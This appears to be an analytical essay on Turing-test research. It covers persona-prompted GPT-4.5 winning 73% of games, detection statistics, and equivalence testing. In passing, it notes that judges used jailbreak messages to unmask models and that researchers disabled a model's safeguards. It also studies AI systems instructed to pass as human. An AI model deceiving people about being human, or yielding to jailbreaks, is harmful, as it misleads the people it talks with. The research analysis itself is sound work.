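Jones and Bergen answer the charge of trickery by pointing out that the test is a forced choice. To win more than half its games, an AI must seem more human than the real people it faces, so they think superficial tricks can explain why a model fails but not why it succeeds. This is only partly convincing. A model does need more than slang to hold a sensible conversation for four or five replies, but GPT-4.5 could already do that with the plain prompt, and it still lost most of its games. It won most of them when it was given a persona, whether one calls that a trick or a skill.

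### What judges asked and how they decided

Jones and Bergen sorted the games by what the judges did, and a game could fall into several categories. Judges made small talk about jobs and daily activities in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the partner was human in 19%, and tested whether the partner knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game, in 13%. They asked questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined judges would ask, in only 12%.

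Judges were most often right when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges did either. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that models' training data contains a great deal of text about what it is like to be in love or feel the wind on one's face. They also point out that the unusual strategies may have worked because skilful judges chose them. Researchers would have to assign strategies at random to find out whether the strategies themselves help.

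After each verdict, judges explained their choice in their own words. The most common reasons were linguistic style (27%), such as a typo or a casual phrase, and the flow of the conversation (23%), such as a partner dodging questions. Many judges cited a gut feeling. Judges were right most often when they relied on how directly a partner handled questions, or on a partner not knowing something an AI would know.

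These reasons help explain how a persona could win so many games. Its instructions concerned style and character, and judges paid a lot of attention to both. A real person who typed in full sentences, or was curt because of the time limit, could easily seem less human by the same standards. Judges who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at picking out the real person, and age made no consistent difference either.

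### Being wrong 73% of the time

Judges correctly identified the human in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. Multiplying z(27%), which is −0.61, by √2 gives a d′ of −0.87, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.11 to −0.64. The judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 185 of its 254 games, compared with the roughly 127 expected from guessing. Neither chance nor a preference for one side of the screen plausibly explains that difference.

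The judges were therefore responding to a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the people, but they interpreted it backwards. If each judge had given the opposite answer, they would have been right 73% of the time. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the human comparators is more than twice the gap between GPT-4 and its human comparators in 2024, and in the opposite direction. An AI that won every game would be perfectly distinguishable from people, because anyone who knew its record could identify it every time by choosing the partner who seemed less human.

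The judges couldn't have used this information, because they got no feedback and didn't know which AI they had. Reversing every answer would have made them less accurate against ELIZA, GPT-4o and both models with the plain prompt. Over all 1,023 games, it would have lowered their accuracy from 53% to 47%. Reversing answers helps only someone who knows that the AI is GPT-4.5 playing this character.

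Three descriptions of such results are easy to confuse:

- An AI is *mistaken for human* when a judge decides that it is the human. This can happen often even if the judge recognises real people more often still, as with GPT-4 in 2024.
- An AI is *preferred* when judges take it for the human more often than they take the real person, which means a win rate above 50% in a three-party test. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt was preferred by both groups of judges. In the transcript study by Rathi and colleagues, the most successful version of GPT-4 was also judged human more often than real people were.
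- An AI is *indistinguishable* from people when nothing in the conversation gives a judge any help in telling which is which. A win rate of 73% rules this out.

Reports of the study often confuse being indistinguishable from a human with being chosen over one. In the UC San Diego article, Jones says it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". The GPT-4.5 result is different, and in one respect more worrying, because judges chose it over the real person nearly three times in four. A perfect imitation of the average participant would have fooled them half the time.

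Jones and Bergen acknowledge that AIs doing significantly better than people "might suggest they have failed at the test of indistinguishability". They reply that the test measures how well a partner fits the judge's idea of a human, or how badly it fits the judge's idea of an AI, rather than humanlikeness itself. Real people also differ in how well they fit these ideas. If two people competed as partners, one might win most of the games through personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner wasn't human.

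A win rate above 50% doesn't by itself show that the AI is unlike any human, because a person who seems more human than most would also win more than half of their games against randomly chosen people. How many people could win 73% of games depends on how much people consistently differ in how human they seem. If lasting differences between people account for half of the variance, and the way a particular conversation goes accounts for the other half, about one person in seven would be convincing enough to win that often. If lasting differences account for only a tenth of the variance, fewer than one in two hundred would. Each participant was the human partner in up to four games, and Jones and Bergen have published the data, so an analyst could estimate which case is closer to the truth.

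The reply doesn't restore the claim that judges can't tell the difference, though, because GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from the average participant in the same sense that an unusually charming person is. But it does show that the difference may come from the particular character GPT-4.5 was playing rather than from its being a machine, and another prompt could produce a different character.

### What a win rate of 50% can hide

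Jones and Bergen argue that a three-party test supports a stronger conclusion than a two-party test. They write that a model that does well in a two-party test may just be easy to mistake for a human, but a model that wins 50% of three-party games is "indistinguishable from one". Making judges choose between the AI and a person does remove their tendency to answer "human", but the conclusion still doesn't follow. A 50% win rate is an average, so some judges could reliably identify the human while others usually pick the AI.

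An AI can have a win rate of exactly 50% even when every judge can tell the partners apart. For example, suppose 100 judges all notice that one partner uses a lot of slang, and that partner is usually the AI. Half of the judges think slang is a sign of a real person, and the other half think it is a sign of a bot overdoing its imitation of one. The suspicious half are right 80% of the time (d′ = 1.19), and the trusting half are right 20% of the time (d′ = −1.19), which gives the AI an average win rate of 50%.

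Suppose that half of 100 judges identify the human 80% of the time and the other half choose the AI 80% of the time. If each judge plays once, the group produces the same data as 100 people tossing coins. In a large sample, two games per judge are enough to reveal that the two halves exist, though not which half a particular judge belongs to. A coin-tosser is right twice or wrong twice in 50% of cases, while one of these judges is in 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

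Nartker and colleagues faced a similar problem, because each of their participants could be surprised only once. Their pooled result shows whether the group has some ability, but not how that ability is distributed among its members. An average above chance could come from a minority who saw the line clearly. In a detection study, judges can also be reliably wrong, so people with opposite beliefs can cancel each other out and bring the average to zero.

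LLaMa-3.1-405B with a persona had a combined win rate of 56%, close to an even split, and UC San Diego's article describes the model as statistically indistinguishable from the humans. But Prolific workers chose it in 65% of games and students in only 45%. If the two groups judged alike, a gap this large would arise by chance in about two of every thousand comparisons. The 56% is an average of one group that clearly favoured the AI and another that may have leaned slightly towards the real person, so a different mix of judges would have produced a different figure.

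Results can also cancel out across the human comparators or the questions. Judges may reliably recognise talkative people as human and mistake quiet ones for the AI, or do well when they type nonsense and badly when they ask about the weather. A win rate of 50% means the AI and the people are evenly matched on average, for these judges asking these questions. The AI would be indistinguishable only if accuracy stayed near 50% within every such group, and a study can check this only if it has enough games in each.

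### The person on the other side

Every win rate also depends on the people the AI was compared with. The human partners were told to persuade the judge that they were human, but they may not have tried hard. Students took part for course credit and Prolific workers for pay, and each person had to complete eight rounds. Jones and Bergen suggest offering rewards to see whether judges become more accurate. Rewarding the human partners would also be worth testing, since a bored person who answers "idk" to everything is easy for a model to beat.

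ELIZA's results limit how much of GPT-4.5's success could be due to unconvincing human partners. Any human partner unconvincing enough to lose to every opponent would have lost to ELIZA too. ELIZA won 23% of its games, so at most about 23% of the human partners can have been that bad. Even if all of ELIZA's wins came from such people, GPT-4.5 must have won about 65% of its games against the rest to reach 73% overall. This limit doesn't cover people who were merely dull, who may have beaten ELIZA but lost to a lively chatbot.

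Shared background may have helped the students. A student judge could ask a fellow student about campus lunch spots or current slang, while Prolific workers had less in common with one another. Jones and Bergen gave the models some of this background, such as current psychology courses for games with students and the rate of pay for games with Prolific workers, but all six AIs still won less often against students. Students were also more accurate with nearly every strategy, including ones unrelated to campus life, so they may have been better judges or more convincing partners. The study can't separate these explanations because the judges and the human partners changed together. Pairing student judges with Prolific workers as the human partners, and Prolific judges with students, would show which change matters.

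Age might also play a part. The persona was a 19-year-old, close to the students in age and about twenty years younger than the average Prolific worker. A slangy teenager may have seemed more human next to a middle-aged person typing carefully than next to another student. Age can't be the whole explanation, because ELIZA and the models with the plain prompt also did better with Prolific workers.

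The largest gap in the comparison is that only GPT-4.5 was given a persona. The researchers had selected the persona for its success, whereas the people had to work out for themselves how to seem human. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but they didn't test this. If people with that instruction won half their games against GPT-4.5, the model's 73% win rate would mostly reflect the advantage of playing the character over behaving ordinarily. If they still lost most games, the model would be better than people at playing the character. Turing's paper describes a similar arrangement in some passages, where the man and the machine both pretend to be a woman, so both have to deceive the judge.

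## Whether the difference is missing or the judge misses it

GPT-4.5's win rate of 73% shows that its conversations differed from those of the people it played against. A result near 50% is harder to interpret, because the conversations may contain no clues about which partner is the AI, or they may contain many that the judges miss.

Suppose people make at least one typo in 40% of conversations, an AI never makes any, and the two are otherwise alike. A judge who answers "human" whenever there is a typo and "AI" otherwise will correctly identify 40% of the people and all of the AIs, or 70% overall. A judge who ignores typos can only guess, and will be right half the time. If the AI's developers then make it produce typos as often as people do, both judges will score 50%. So a study that finds 50% may have tested the improved AI, or the old one with judges who ignored typos.

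The same reasoning gives an exact limit. Let p(x) be the probability that a person produces a particular conversation x, and q(x) the probability that the AI does. With equal numbers of each, the best possible judge answers "human" whenever p(x) is larger than q(x), and is right this often:

best accuracy = ½ + ¼ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible conversations. In the typo example there are only two kinds, with and without typos, and p and q differ by 0.4 for each, which gives a limit of 70%. Nobody knows p and q for real conversations, so researchers can't calculate the limit. But if even one judge, whether a person or a program, reliably beats chance, the limit must be above 50%. If judges fail, it could still be above 50%, because they may have missed a real difference. Recruiting more ordinary judges gives a more precise estimate of how well ordinary judges do, but reveals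 little about the limit.

### GPT-4 and GPT-5 as writers and as judges

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues tried to measure separately whether AI and human answers differ and whether judges notice the difference. They used short written answers, not conversations. People and GPT models read eight brief stories about situations such as deception, irony and misunderstanding, and explained what a character was thinking or doing. Nobody told the models to imitate a human. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so that judges couldn't spot the AI by its mistakes, and paired each AI answer with a human one.

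Each of 3,824 human judges then read one story and one pair of answers. Some had to pick the human's answer and others the AI's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also served as judges, each on pairs that included its own answers.

To find out how much information the answers contained, Zhao and colleagues measured twelve features of each, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and emotional words. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict which of two answers came from a person based on the differences between them. It was right for 98.3% of pairs with GPT-4 and 92.5% with GPT-5. Human and GPT-5 answers therefore still differed in ways a program could detect, at least when it had learned from labelled examples of that model's answers.

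The published d′ values for the judges need to be divided by √2 before they are compared with values from two-party tests. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ as z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where a hit means answering "first" when the correct answer was "first". An unbiased judge with accuracy p has a hit rate of p and a false-alarm rate of 1 − p, so this difference is 2 × z(p). The d′ that corresponds to a two-party test is √2 × z(p).

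A second feature of the calculation has the opposite effect, making the figures for very good judges too low. Zhao and colleagues calculated d′ for each pair of answers from only eight judgements, with the usual correction for rates of 0% and 100%, so even eight correct judgements give a d′ of only 2.56. The accuracies below, which Zhao and colleagues don't report, are estimates that allow for this.

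| Judges and answers | Asked to find | Published d′ | Divided by √2 | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging GPT-4 | the AI | 1.36 | 0.96 | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 | the human | 1.10 | 0.78 | 73% |
| People judging GPT-5 | the AI | 0.77 | 0.54 | 66% |
| People judging GPT-5 | the human | 0.27 | 0.19 | 56% |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | the AI | 0.79 | 0.56 | 65% |
| GPT-4 judging GPT-4 | the human | −1.11 | −0.78 | 27% |
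| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | the AI | 2.09 | 1.48 | 92% |
| GPT-5 judging GPT-5 | the human | 2.01 | 1.42 | 90% |

People who were asked which answer in each GPT-5 pair was human scored close to chance. GPT-5, judging the same pairs, did about as well as the trained classifier. A study that used only human judges and asked only that question might have concluded that GPT-5's answers were almost indistinguishable from people's.

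Both explanations account for part of the decline from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The classifier's accuracy fell from about 3.0 to 2.0 on the d′ scale, so roughly a third of the measured difference disappeared. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because a score so close to 100% could correspond to a much larger d′. The human judges' sensitivity fell further, by nearly half when they looked for the AI and by three quarters when they looked for the human.

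Zhao and colleagues looked for the reason by fitting a second model, which predicted the judges' choices from the same twelve features. If the classifier gives the features weights a₁ to a₁₂ and the model of the judges gives them weights b₁ to b₁₂, the match between the two is

alignment = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²)

A score of 1 means judges weigh the features exactly as the classifier does, and −1 means they read every one backwards. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, human judges' score fell from 0.78 to 0.62 when they looked for the AI, and from 0.70 to 0.35 when they looked for the human. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and judges rightly took length as a sign of AI. They kept using length with GPT-5, although its answers were not longer than people's. They gave little weight to its denser punctuation and lack of typos, which did distinguish it from people. Zhao and colleagues suggest that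 people were applying rules learned from older models.

The same analysis explains GPT-4's odd results as a judge. GPT-4 tended to pick the longer answer whether it was asked to find the AI or the human. Length was the most informative feature, but GPT-4 used it the same way in both tasks, so it did much worse than chance in one of them.

The effect of the question on people is more surprising, because with one human answer and one AI answer on the screen, finding either one also identifies the other. Yet people were about ten points more accurate with GPT-5 when they looked for the AI than when they looked for the human. Perhaps they have clearer ideas about how an AI writes than about how people write, and search for signs of whatever they have been asked to find. Jones and Bergen asked the judges in their three-party games to find the human, which was the harder question in the GPT-5 comparison.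 Nobody knows whether asking them to find the AI would have lowered GPT-4.5's win rate. Giving each question to a random half of the judges would settle this.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the features that predicted the judges' choices with the reasons the judges gave. People's accounts were moderately accurate, with alignments of 0.64 and 0.62 in the GPT-4 study. GPT-5's alignment was only 0.30. For example, its explanations described greater detail as a sign of AI, although its choices associated greater detail with humans. These results are a reason to be cautious about judges' explanations in detection studies, especially when the judge is an AI.

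The 92.5% figure isn't a reliable estimate for conversations. Persona prompts tell a model to change its punctuation and typos, and GPT-5 had no such prompt. Short chat messages also give a classifier less text to analyze. But in conversations too, a near-chance result from human judges is compatible with a large difference between the texts.

### The same conversations, different judges

Rathi and colleagues' transcripts allow a similar comparison using real conversations. The live judges beat chance, but the students who read the transcripts did not. Rathi and colleagues also ran a statistical detector on the transcripts. It uses a small language model to estimate how probable the partner's wording is, then changes a few words and measures how far the probability falls. The fall tends to be larger for text that an AI wrote. The detector was right 69% of the time, which slightly overstates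 its accuracy because they chose the best cut-off on the same transcripts they tested. Even so, the transcripts contained information that helped distinguish AI from human partners, although the students scored at chance.

The students did notice some differences. They recognised ELIZA reliably, but they judged the most successful version of GPT-4 human 78% of the time, compared with 58.2% for real people (d′ = −0.57). Their average of 48.6% combined good detection of ELIZA with reversed detection of GPT-4.

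GPT-4 did even worse as a reader, with 36.4% correct. It identified ELIZA every time, but it called 70.9% of the partners played by the best version of GPT-4 human and only 34.8% of the real people (a d′ of −0.94). Its accuracy rose to 58% when it read 50 transcripts in a row and could look back at the earlier ones and its verdicts. Rathi and colleagues say that this matches the students, but the 58.2% they compare it with is the share of real people the students recognised, not the students' overall accuracy. With only 50 transcripts, 58% could also easily be chance.

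Unlike someone reading the transcript, a live judge chooses the questions and so partly determines how much information the conversation will contain. This means that p and q in the formula above depend on what the judge asks. If the judge asks nothing that people and the AI would answer differently, even a perfect reader cannot tell them apart. Live judges can also notice how long replies take, which a transcript leaves out.

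A much larger project contains both kinds of test. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests, with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, across six tasks that include captioning images, associating words, naming the main colour of a picture and holding a conversation. An earlier version of the paper, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the details. In the conversation task, two partners chatted about a set topic without knowing whether the other was human, and judges later read the conversation. The judges correctly identified 66% of the human partners and 47% of the AIs. That is a d′ of 0.34, the same as in Jones and Bergen's 2024 test of GPT-4.

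Zhang and colleagues then set up live three-party games on a phone app, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the AI. The judges were right every time, even when the human partners tried to pass for machines. But live questioning was only one of the differences. Judges could also compare the AI with a person. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes answered a sensitive question by stating that it was an AI, and its replies differed from people's in length and timing despite attempts to disguise this. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5-Turbo with a LLaMA-3 model whose safeguards they had disabled, 28 new judges made some mistakes. So the perfect score was partly due to how one commercial chatbot behaved.

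Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to recognise AI sentences. It correctly identified 65% of human sentences and 67% of AI ones, even though it saw only one sentence at a time and the human judges read the whole conversation. The classifier detected the chatbot Blenderbot more easily than any other AI, but when Blenderbot talked to another AI, human judges called it human 67% of the time, slightly more often than they did for people talking to people (64%).

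The classifier's advantage depended on training with examples of the AIs it would later judge. With an AI it wasn't trained on, it did slightly worse than people in the conversation task. It had mostly learned how particular models write, and a person who meets an unknown AI online can't prepare that way.

### Experience and feedback

If judges often miss information that is there, some people should be able to learn to find it. Two studies of written text help to test this. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had people classify articles of up to 1,000 words. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages about 100 words long, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Here is what these studies and the earlier ones found about people with more experience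 of AI:

| Study | Material | Were experienced people more accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, three-party games | Live typed chats | Not consistently |
| Rathi and colleagues | Transcripts of chats | No |
| Milička and colleagues | Pairs of Czech texts | No |
| *Beyond pass or fail* | Pairs of answers | Only with GPT-5, and only when looking for the AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three language tasks | 33 AI experts recognised more AI responses, but no more human ones |
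| *Human or Machine?* | Recorded speech | Yes: 78.8% correct for those most familiar with AI, 64.2% for the least |
| Russell and colleagues | Articles | Yes, by a wide margin |

The result for the AI experts looks like a real difference in sensitivity, since they caught more AIs without rejecting noticeably more people.

The most striking evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, whose first five recruits included four people who never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. These four flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI, a d′ of about 0.1. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and together these five flagged 92.7% of AI articles and under 5% of human ones, a d′ of more than 3. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles,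 some of which had been paraphrased or written to sound more human.

Five people are too few to represent frequent users, and Russell and colleagues selected them by profile. Their skill was also less stable than the majority vote suggests. One of them caught between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude, but only 17% of those by the newer model o1-Pro, and none when o1-Pro had instructions to sound human. This person had relied too heavily on informality as a sign of a human writer.

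The three-party games may have shown no such effect partly because asking how often someone uses chatbots doesn't separate a person who edits AI prose all day from one who asks for recipes. Russell and colleagues' non-experts included people who regularly used language models for tasks other than writing. The experts also relied on formulaic structure and words that AI often uses, such as "crucial", and a persona prompt that produces a few short, slangy messages removes most of those signs. Familiarity with a chatbot's normal style may therefore help people detect a model that writes normally but be of little use against one playing a character. Jones and Bergen's data could be used to test this, because GPT-4.5 and LLaMa played with both persona and plain prompts. If the explanation is right, frequent chatbot users should have done better than other people only against the plain versions.

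Seeing more AI text may not teach people to recognize it if nobody corrects their mistakes, and someone who mistakes a bot for a person on social media usually never finds out. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) used 19 language model researchers to estimate how well people can detect AI text at best. It notes that seeing more mixed human and AI content online doesn't improve detection and may make AI text seem more human.

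Milička and colleagues randomly assigned people either to learn after each pair of texts which one was the AI's or to get their results only at the end. People with immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time (d′ = 0.55), and the others 55.4% (d′ = 0.19). The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair in the feedback group and didn't rise in the other. Random assignment makes this better evidence than any comparison of users with non-users.

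Feedback seems to have helped partly by correcting rules that participants had backwards. Without it, several participants were consistently wrong, and people who gave the highest confidence rating were right less than half the time. Neither pattern appeared in the feedback group.

Zhang and colleagues also gave judges a round of training with feedback, and found at most a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant. Their training was short, and the AI responses came from several different models, so what judges learned from one might not apply to another. Milička and colleagues' texts all came from GPT-4o, given the same instruction. People can probably learn to recognise a particular AI within twenty examples, but there is much less evidence that they can learn to recognise AIs in general that quickly.

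The largest gap in this evidence concerns motivation, because none of these experiments compared judges paid for accuracy with judges paid a flat rate. Judges might have found some of the information they missed if mistakes had reduced their pay.

### Adding a voice

The amount of information also depends on the channel, the form in which the judge receives the conversation. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues recorded people talking to nine speech systems, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude from 2024 and 2025, in dialogues that typically lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 people made 2,968 judgements about whether one of the speakers was human or a machine. They judged real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems' pass rates ranged from 7% to 31%.

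Even the combination least favourable to the judges, 70% for people and 31% for an AI, gives a d′ of 1.02, three times that of the typed test of GPT-4 in 2024. The judges achieved this without questioning anyone. Li and colleagues had also removed several clues that a person on a live call would have. They discarded dialogues in which a system revealed what it was, along with many human conversations that contained interruptions, and they evened out the pauses and the volume.

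Listeners' ratings suggest that the difference lay in rhythm, stress, emotional expression and small imperfections such as "um" and audible breaths, all of which the systems handled badly. The systems came close to people in logical coherence and in remembering what had been said. Li and colleagues also had text-to-speech programs read out dialogues, some of them adapted from real human conversations. These readings passed as human less often than real people did, but more often than most of the nine systems. So human wording wasn't enough to make a synthetic voice convincing, although the systems' way of conversing also made them seem less human.

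Nine general-purpose AI models couldn't reliably separate people from machines in the recordings, although human listeners could. A model that Li and colleagues trained to rate 18 aspects of human-likeness, and then to classify speakers from those ratings, did much better. With GPT-5's written answers, an AI judge detected a difference that people missed. So neither human nor AI judges can serve as a general measure of whether a difference exists.

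In typed conversations with students, GPT-4o passed as human more often than real people did, but in speech it and the other eight systems clearly failed. The claim that GPT-4o is "indistinguishable from a human" therefore can't be judged true or false unless it specifies who is judging and through what channel. A study can support a more specific claim, such as "students couldn't pick it out in five minutes of typing."

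## What "no better than chance" can establish

Even a narrow claim such as "students couldn't pick it out in five minutes of typing" usually depends on a statistical test that failed to find a difference. The usual argument runs like this:

1. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from 50%.
2. Therefore the judges can't tell the AI from a person.
3. Therefore the AI is indistinguishable from a person.

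A significance test calculates how often judges who were all guessing would score at least as far from 50% as the real judges did. If that would happen less than 5% of the time, researchers call the difference significant. Otherwise, the judges may have been guessing, but many other levels of accuracy could easily have produced the same data. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, writes that researchers often mistakenly conclude from a nonsignificant result that an effect is absent.

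In the three-party games, Prolific workers picked the real person over GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt in 44 of 76 games, or 58%. That isn't significantly better than chance, and Jones and Bergen describe the model's win rate in this group as indistinguishable from humans'. But the 95% confidence interval for the workers' accuracy runs from 47% to 68%. Students picked the real person over the same model in 47 of 65 games, or 72%, which is significantly better than chance. The difference between the two groups isn't significant (p of about 0.07), so there is little reason to think the workers lacked an ability the students had.

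Even if a huge study proved that judges score 50%, it would not show that the AI is indistinguishable from a human, because other judges might do better. For the 557 pairs of transcripts in *Inverse Turing Bench*, the people who had held the conversations were right 54.6% of the time. Given the same pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, 89.4%. When the AI had a persona prompt, the people's accuracy fell to 40% and Opus's to 59%, while GPTZero's hardly changed.

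### Thirty-six games in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish than other models had done in English. Models have less Finnish text to learn from, and everyday Finnish is very different from formal Finnish. In their three-party test, the judge typed a question and saw two answers side by side, one from another participant and one from ChatGPT. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict on which answers came from the human. Games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes.

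Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment. Their final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three judges as undecided because they had chosen the lowest of four confidence ratings. The model passed because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, which was the criterion the researchers had preregistered before collecting data.

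Leaving out the undecided verdicts, the judges were right 17 times out of 33 (51.5%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 67%). So their true accuracy could be 65%, as it was for the live judges in Rathi and colleagues' comparison, who clearly had some ability. It could be 60%, roughly what we would expect from the 2024 results for GPT-4 in a three-party test. It could also be 36%, which would mean that judges choose ChatGPT over the real person nearly two times in three. The data do rule out accuracy as high as the 77% that judges achieved against ELIZA.

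A study's power is the probability that it will find a difference of a given size if that difference exists. With 33 decided verdicts, the judges needed 23 right answers, or 70%, to count as significantly better than chance. The next table shows how likely they were to reach that number at various true accuracies, and roughly how many games would raise that probability to 80%, the usual target. These calculations are new, and Segersven and Henttonen don't report them.

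| True accuracy | Power with 33 verdicts | Games needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6% | 780 |
| 60% | 17% | 190 |
| 65% | 36% | 85 |
| 70% | 60% | 47 |
| 75% | 82% | 30 |

If Finnish judges could pick out the human 60% of the time, a study of this size would therefore fail to detect it about five times in six, and the machine would pass. Under this criterion, passing gets easier as the sample gets smaller. Five right answers out of five don't differ significantly from guessing on an exact two-sided test (p = 0.06), so any AI, including ELIZA, would pass a five-game study. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, so they weren't trying to make the test easy.

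Their more detailed data also suggest that the judges could respond to at least some differences. Judges gave a provisional verdict after every question, 178 in all, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. In 23 of these, the judge cited colloquial language as a sign of a human. Only two of the 23 were right and 15 were wrong, because ChatGPT had usually written the more colloquial answer. Among the 24 verdicts based on what judges knew about the abilities and limits of language models, right ones outnumbered wrong ones by seven, although this difference was not quite significant. Right and wrong verdicts seem to have come out nearly even overall because one cue misled judges while others helped them.

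### Seven of ten and thirteen of twenty

Wellyanto and colleagues interpreted small samples much more cautiously. In their Personal Imitation Game, a judge chats with two partners who both claim to be the same person, someone the judge knows. Their AI system imitated the paper's lead author, using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The judges were his friends.

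In 10 games, the AI competed with a human friend who was also imitating the author, and judges chose the AI 7 times (95% interval 40% to 89%, p = 0.34). In 20 others, it competed with the author himself, and judges correctly chose him 13 times (95% interval 43% to 82%, p = 0.26). Neither result differs significantly from chance.

Wellyanto and colleagues don't claim that the AI passed as the author, although it would have by the Finnish criterion. They write that their study is "powered only for large effects" and treat both percentages as suggestive. They also don't claim that the author was more convincing than his imitation, even though he won almost two thirds of the games. If judges had been right in 65 of 100 independent games instead of 13 of 20, the percentage would be the same but the p-value would be about 0.004.

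A small study can still establish a large difference from chance. In one condition of *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025), 27 of 29 participants identified their partner correctly, a result that guessing would almost never produce.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that accuracy is close to 50%, researchers need to reverse the assumption they start from. An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and looks for evidence against that. An equivalence test assumes that there is a difference large enough to matter and looks for evidence against that instead. Medical researchers use it to check, for example, that a cheaper drug isn't worse than an expensive one, as Lakens (2016) explains. The most common version consists of two one-sided tests:

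1. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, such as 5 percentage points. Any accuracy between 45% and 55% will then count as practically equal to chance.
2. They test whether the data rule out a true accuracy of 55% or more.
3. They test whether the data rule out a true accuracy of 45% or less.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, they conclude that the true accuracy lies between 45% and 55%.

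This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests allows a 5% error rate.

If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, the number of games needed for 80% power with a margin of m is approximately

n = ¼ × (1.645 + 1.282)² / m²

The ¼ is the variance of a single right-or-wrong verdict when accuracy is 50%. The 1.645 is z(95%), which comes from the 5% significance level. The 1.282 is z(90%), because a study with 80% power has a 20% chance of failing, split equally between the two tests. Halving the margin quadruples the number of games required, from about 214 for a margin of 10 points to about 857 for a margin of 5 points (m = 0.05).

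With 857 games, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either side of the observed accuracy. To keep the whole interval within the margin of 45% to 55%, the judges have to score between 47.8% and 52.2%. If their true accuracy is 52%, they will score in that narrower range only about 54% of the time. Raising that chance back to 80% would take about 1,700 games. These figures assume the games are independent, but several games by the same judge usually provide less information than as many games by different judges.

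The 90% interval for the 33 Finnish verdicts extends 14 points in each direction, so even a 50/50 split could not have shown equivalence to chance within 10 points.

A researcher who only wants to show that judges do *no better* than chance only needs to test their accuracy against the upper limit. That takes about 620 games for a margin of 5 points and 155 for a margin of 10. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passes this test easily, because judges were right in only 69 of 254 games and the data rule out any accuracy above about 32%. LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona does not pass it with student judges, who were right in 59 of 108 games, or 55%, and whose true accuracy could be as high as 62%. Jones and Bergen count both results as passes.

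*BEAGLE* (2026) includes an equivalence test for a different kind of imitation. BEAGLE is a program that imitates beginners learning to code. Seventy-one people watched code being written on a screen and judged whether it came from a real student or an AI. They were right in 52.8% of 852 verdicts, with a d′ of 0.15. The equivalence margin was a d′ of 0.3, and the data ruled out anything larger (p = 0.038), so the paper concludes that the program's coding and the students' are perceptually equivalent within that margin.

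The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, since the test would not have ruled out a d′ of 0.25 (p of about 0.11). The same verdicts came close to showing that people did better than chance (p = 0.053, one-sided). These results are compatible because people may have a real but very small ability to tell the difference. The p-values were calculated as if each person's twelve verdicts were independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than they suggest.

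### Choosing the margin

*Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research* describes several ways to set the equivalence margin by choosing the smallest effect worth caring about. In a detection study, that choice should depend on how the result will be used.

A person who decides whether to trust strangers online with 55% accuracy makes only five more correct decisions in every hundred than a coin toss would. A margin of 5 points seems strict enough to support a claim that people can't protect themselves by their own judgement, and 10 points might also be enough.

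A website that collects reports from many users needs a narrower margin, because an ability that is negligible in one person could still be useful in a crowd. Suppose 101 people judge the same account, each with a 55% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, or about 98% if each person's chance is 60%. Real users share misconceptions, such as the Finnish judges' trust in colloquial language, so combining their judgments would improve accuracy less than this.

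Showing that an AI converses just as people do requires an even narrower margin, because any reliable difference counts against the claim. A margin of 2 points would take about 5,350 games, and the result would still apply only to the average judge in that study.

Researchers also need to fix the margin before they see the data. Otherwise they can choose one just wide enough to include their result. For the Finnish verdicts, that margin would be about 16 points, and the claim would become that judges are right between 34% and 66% of the time.

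### What detecting ELIZA shows

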